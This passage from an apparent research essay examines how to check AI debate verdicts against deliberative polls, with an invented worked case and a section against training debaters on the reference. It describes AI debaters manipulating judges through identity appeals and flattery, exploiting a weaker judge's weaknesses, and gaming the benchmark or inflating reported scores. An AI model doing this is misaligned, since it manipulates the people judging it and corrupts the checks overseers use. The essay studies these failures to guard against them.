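| Different population | Weight the judges to match the deliberators on party, age and baseline view | The mismatch shrinks |
| Different date | Repeat the poll's baseline survey, and rerun a few discussion groups | The baseline or the shift has changed since the poll |
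| Different information | Make half the debaters work from the poll's briefing | The mismatch shrinks in those debates |
| Debaters exploited the judge's identity | Hide half the judges' profiles from the debaters | The mismatch shrinks when the profiles are hidden |
| Distorted deliberation | Run new groups with different facilitators and evenly divided tables, and have other people study the briefing alone | The new participants finish closer to the judges |

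The table runs roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Weighting the judges requires no new data, while new deliberating groups may cost as much as the rest of the experiment.

The test for identity needs the most care. Debaters who know a judge is a churchgoing Republican could appeal to her loyalties instead of giving her reasons. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots framing their arguments in terms of political values significantly influenced the attitudes of its 336 participants. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them.

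Knowing the judge isn't always harmful, because a debater could use the same profile to choose relevant facts. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges human backgrounds and compared debaters who knew those backgrounds with debaters who didn't. They concluded that these judges show particular promise when debaters tailor arguments to them. The study used AI judges and factual questions, so a researcher would have to repeat the comparison with human judges and a question of value.

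A debater can also exploit identity without knowing anything about the judge, for example by claiming to belong to a party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test for this. In the study, 1,983 American adults talked with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and, independently of its party, agreed or disagreed with them. These combinations changed how people felt about the two parties but not their own positions on the issue, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later. If party labels have as little effect on debate verdicts as they had on those positions, tailored arguments are the greater danger. Researchers can measure the labels' effect on verdicts by randomly swapping them between the two debaters.

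The test for distorted deliberation is the hardest to interpret. If people who study the briefing without discussing it don't change their minds, like the Tanzanians who only watched a film, the groups may have pressured their members, or discussion may have given people good reasons that the briefing lacked. It would be a stronger sign of distortion if new groups with the same briefing but different facilitators and seating ended with different views.

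Sometimes the mismatch will remain after all these tests. One procedure may then have led to better judgements than the other, and the researcher will have to read the transcripts and compare the reasons people gave. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and consider those that benefit the AI company especially worrying. One of their proposals would let chatbots use people's past conversations without informing them. If debates increased support for this and deliberation reduced it, the researcher should look closely at how the debaters had argued.

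The researcher should also run these tests on a random sample of the matches, to catch shared errors.

### An invented case

A deliberative poll moves average support for the monthly payment from 5.0 to 4.2, a shift of −0.8. Two years later, 400 judges read debates on the same question, and their average goes from 5.0 to 5.6, a shift of +0.6. The shifts differ by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

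The researcher starts with the easiest tests. The judges' survey used the term "basic income" where the poll used "cash grants", but new judges shift by about the same amount with either wording. The judges were younger than the deliberators, and weighting them to match lowers their shift from +0.6 to +0.4. A new survey of the poll's population gives an average of 5.1, close to the 5.0 of two years earlier, so opinion shows no sign of having changed.

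Next, the researcher recruits 1,600 more judges and randomly assigns them to four versions of the debate. After weighting, the average shifts are as follows.

| Debaters' sources | Debaters know the judge's profile | Profile hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| The poll's briefing | +0.3 | −0.5 |

Hiding the profile lowers the shift by 0.8 points whichever sources the debaters use. Giving the debaters the poll's briefing lowers it by only 0.1 points. Each effect has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the profile clearly matters and the sources may not. Testing the two causes together also lets the researcher see whether they interact, which testing them one after the other would not.

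With the profile hidden and the briefing shared, the judges' shift is −0.5, compared with −0.8 for the deliberators. The remaining difference of 0.3 is barely small enough to be due to chance. To test for group pressure anyway, the researcher asks another 400 people to spend a weekend studying the briefing alone. Their shift is −0.6, so group pressure seems unlikely to have produced most of the deliberators' shift.

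The researcher still needs to find out whether the debaters exploited what they knew about the judges or used it to give them relevant information. The system arguing for the payment might tell a judge from a small town that $1,000 buys more where rents are low, which is relevant to the decision. It might also tell her that economists in big cities have always looked down on places like hers, which is irrelevant. The researcher can have people remove such appeals to identity from the transcripts and show the edited debates to new judges. If the shift falls from +0.4 to about −0.4, the appeals to identity were responsible, and the original verdicts should carry little weight.

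Another option is to tell the original judges what the debaters knew about them and let them reconsider. If Maria changes her answer after learning that the debater chose its words to flatter people from her town, she does not endorse her original verdict on reflection. If she keeps it, the result is ambiguous, because people often defend opinions they were manipulated into holding.

### A match can hide different reasons

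Suppose the debate and the poll both lower support for the payment from 5.0 to 4.2. The deliberators may have changed their minds because they learned that it would cost $3 trillion a year, and the judges because a debater called the recipients lazy. Dale and colleagues accept that a chatbot could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore recommend also testing whether the conversations leave people with true beliefs and represent different viewpoints fairly.

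The difference matters when the question changes. If Congress proposed a smaller programme that cost $300 billion, the deliberators might support it because their main objection no longer applied. The judges would still oppose it, since the same people would receive the money. The debates would then give the wrong answer on the smaller programme, even though they gave the "right" one on the original payment.

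To test whether the two groups agreed for the same reasons, a researcher could ask both of them, after the main survey, about versions of the payment that differ in one respect, such as the cost, the recipients or the effect on work. If the deliberators' support depends on the cost and the judges' doesn't, the two groups agreed for different reasons. Carro and colleagues did something similar with factual claims in one of their 2026 experiments, where they asked judges after the debate about a different claim on the same general topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance, so it is uncertain whether what judges learn from a debate carries over even to a closely related question.

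Asking people for their reasons is easier, and Hewitt and colleagues had participants explain in their own words whether the conversation had changed their views. But people don't always know what influenced them. A judge who was swayed by an insult to the recipients may sincerely say that she was worried about the cost.

### Why debaters should not train on the reference

If developers rewarded debaters whenever the judges' verdict matched the deliberated view, the match would no longer be a reliable check on the debates, because debaters would learn to produce it by whatever method was easiest. For example, if flattering judges from small towns brought their answers closer to the poll's, training would reward flattery. Agreement would rise without the debates getting any better at helping people think.

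A similar problem has already occurred with a different training target. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which researchers trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge became more accurate on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit its weaknesses. The researchers could detect this because mathematics problems have correct answers. On the monthly payment, the deliberated view is the closest thing to a correct answer, so once the debaters have trained on it, there is no independent standard for detecting such exploitation.

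Training on the reference would also teach debaters to reproduce its mistakes. If a poll's briefing overstated the number of people who would stop working, a debater that corrected the figure would move judges away from the poll's result and lose its reward. Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not optimise for their benchmark. Dale and colleagues add that a perfect correlation isn't the goal, but they regard a correlation of zero, or especially a negative one, as a cause for concern.

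Developers can spoil the check without training on it directly. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its debaters, each with a true correlation of 0.40 with the polls. If chance errors of about 0.1 affect each measurement independently, the highest-scoring version will appear to have a correlation of about 0.59. If the company releases that version and reports its score, it exaggerates how closely the debates match deliberation, even if nobody meant to mislead.

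Dale and colleagues want to make testing cheaper by having AI systems simulate the users and running experiments on real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. Developers could then check every new model. But they could also try thousands of versions against the same polls, and might end up optimizing for the polls instead of using them as a check.

The best protection is to use polls whose results the developer has not seen. An outside group could run a new deliberative poll, keep the results secret until the developer has finished training the debaters, and use each question for only one major test. If the debates then correlate at 0.80 with the published polls but only 0.30 with the new one, the debaters have probably learned the old results instead of a better way to argue.
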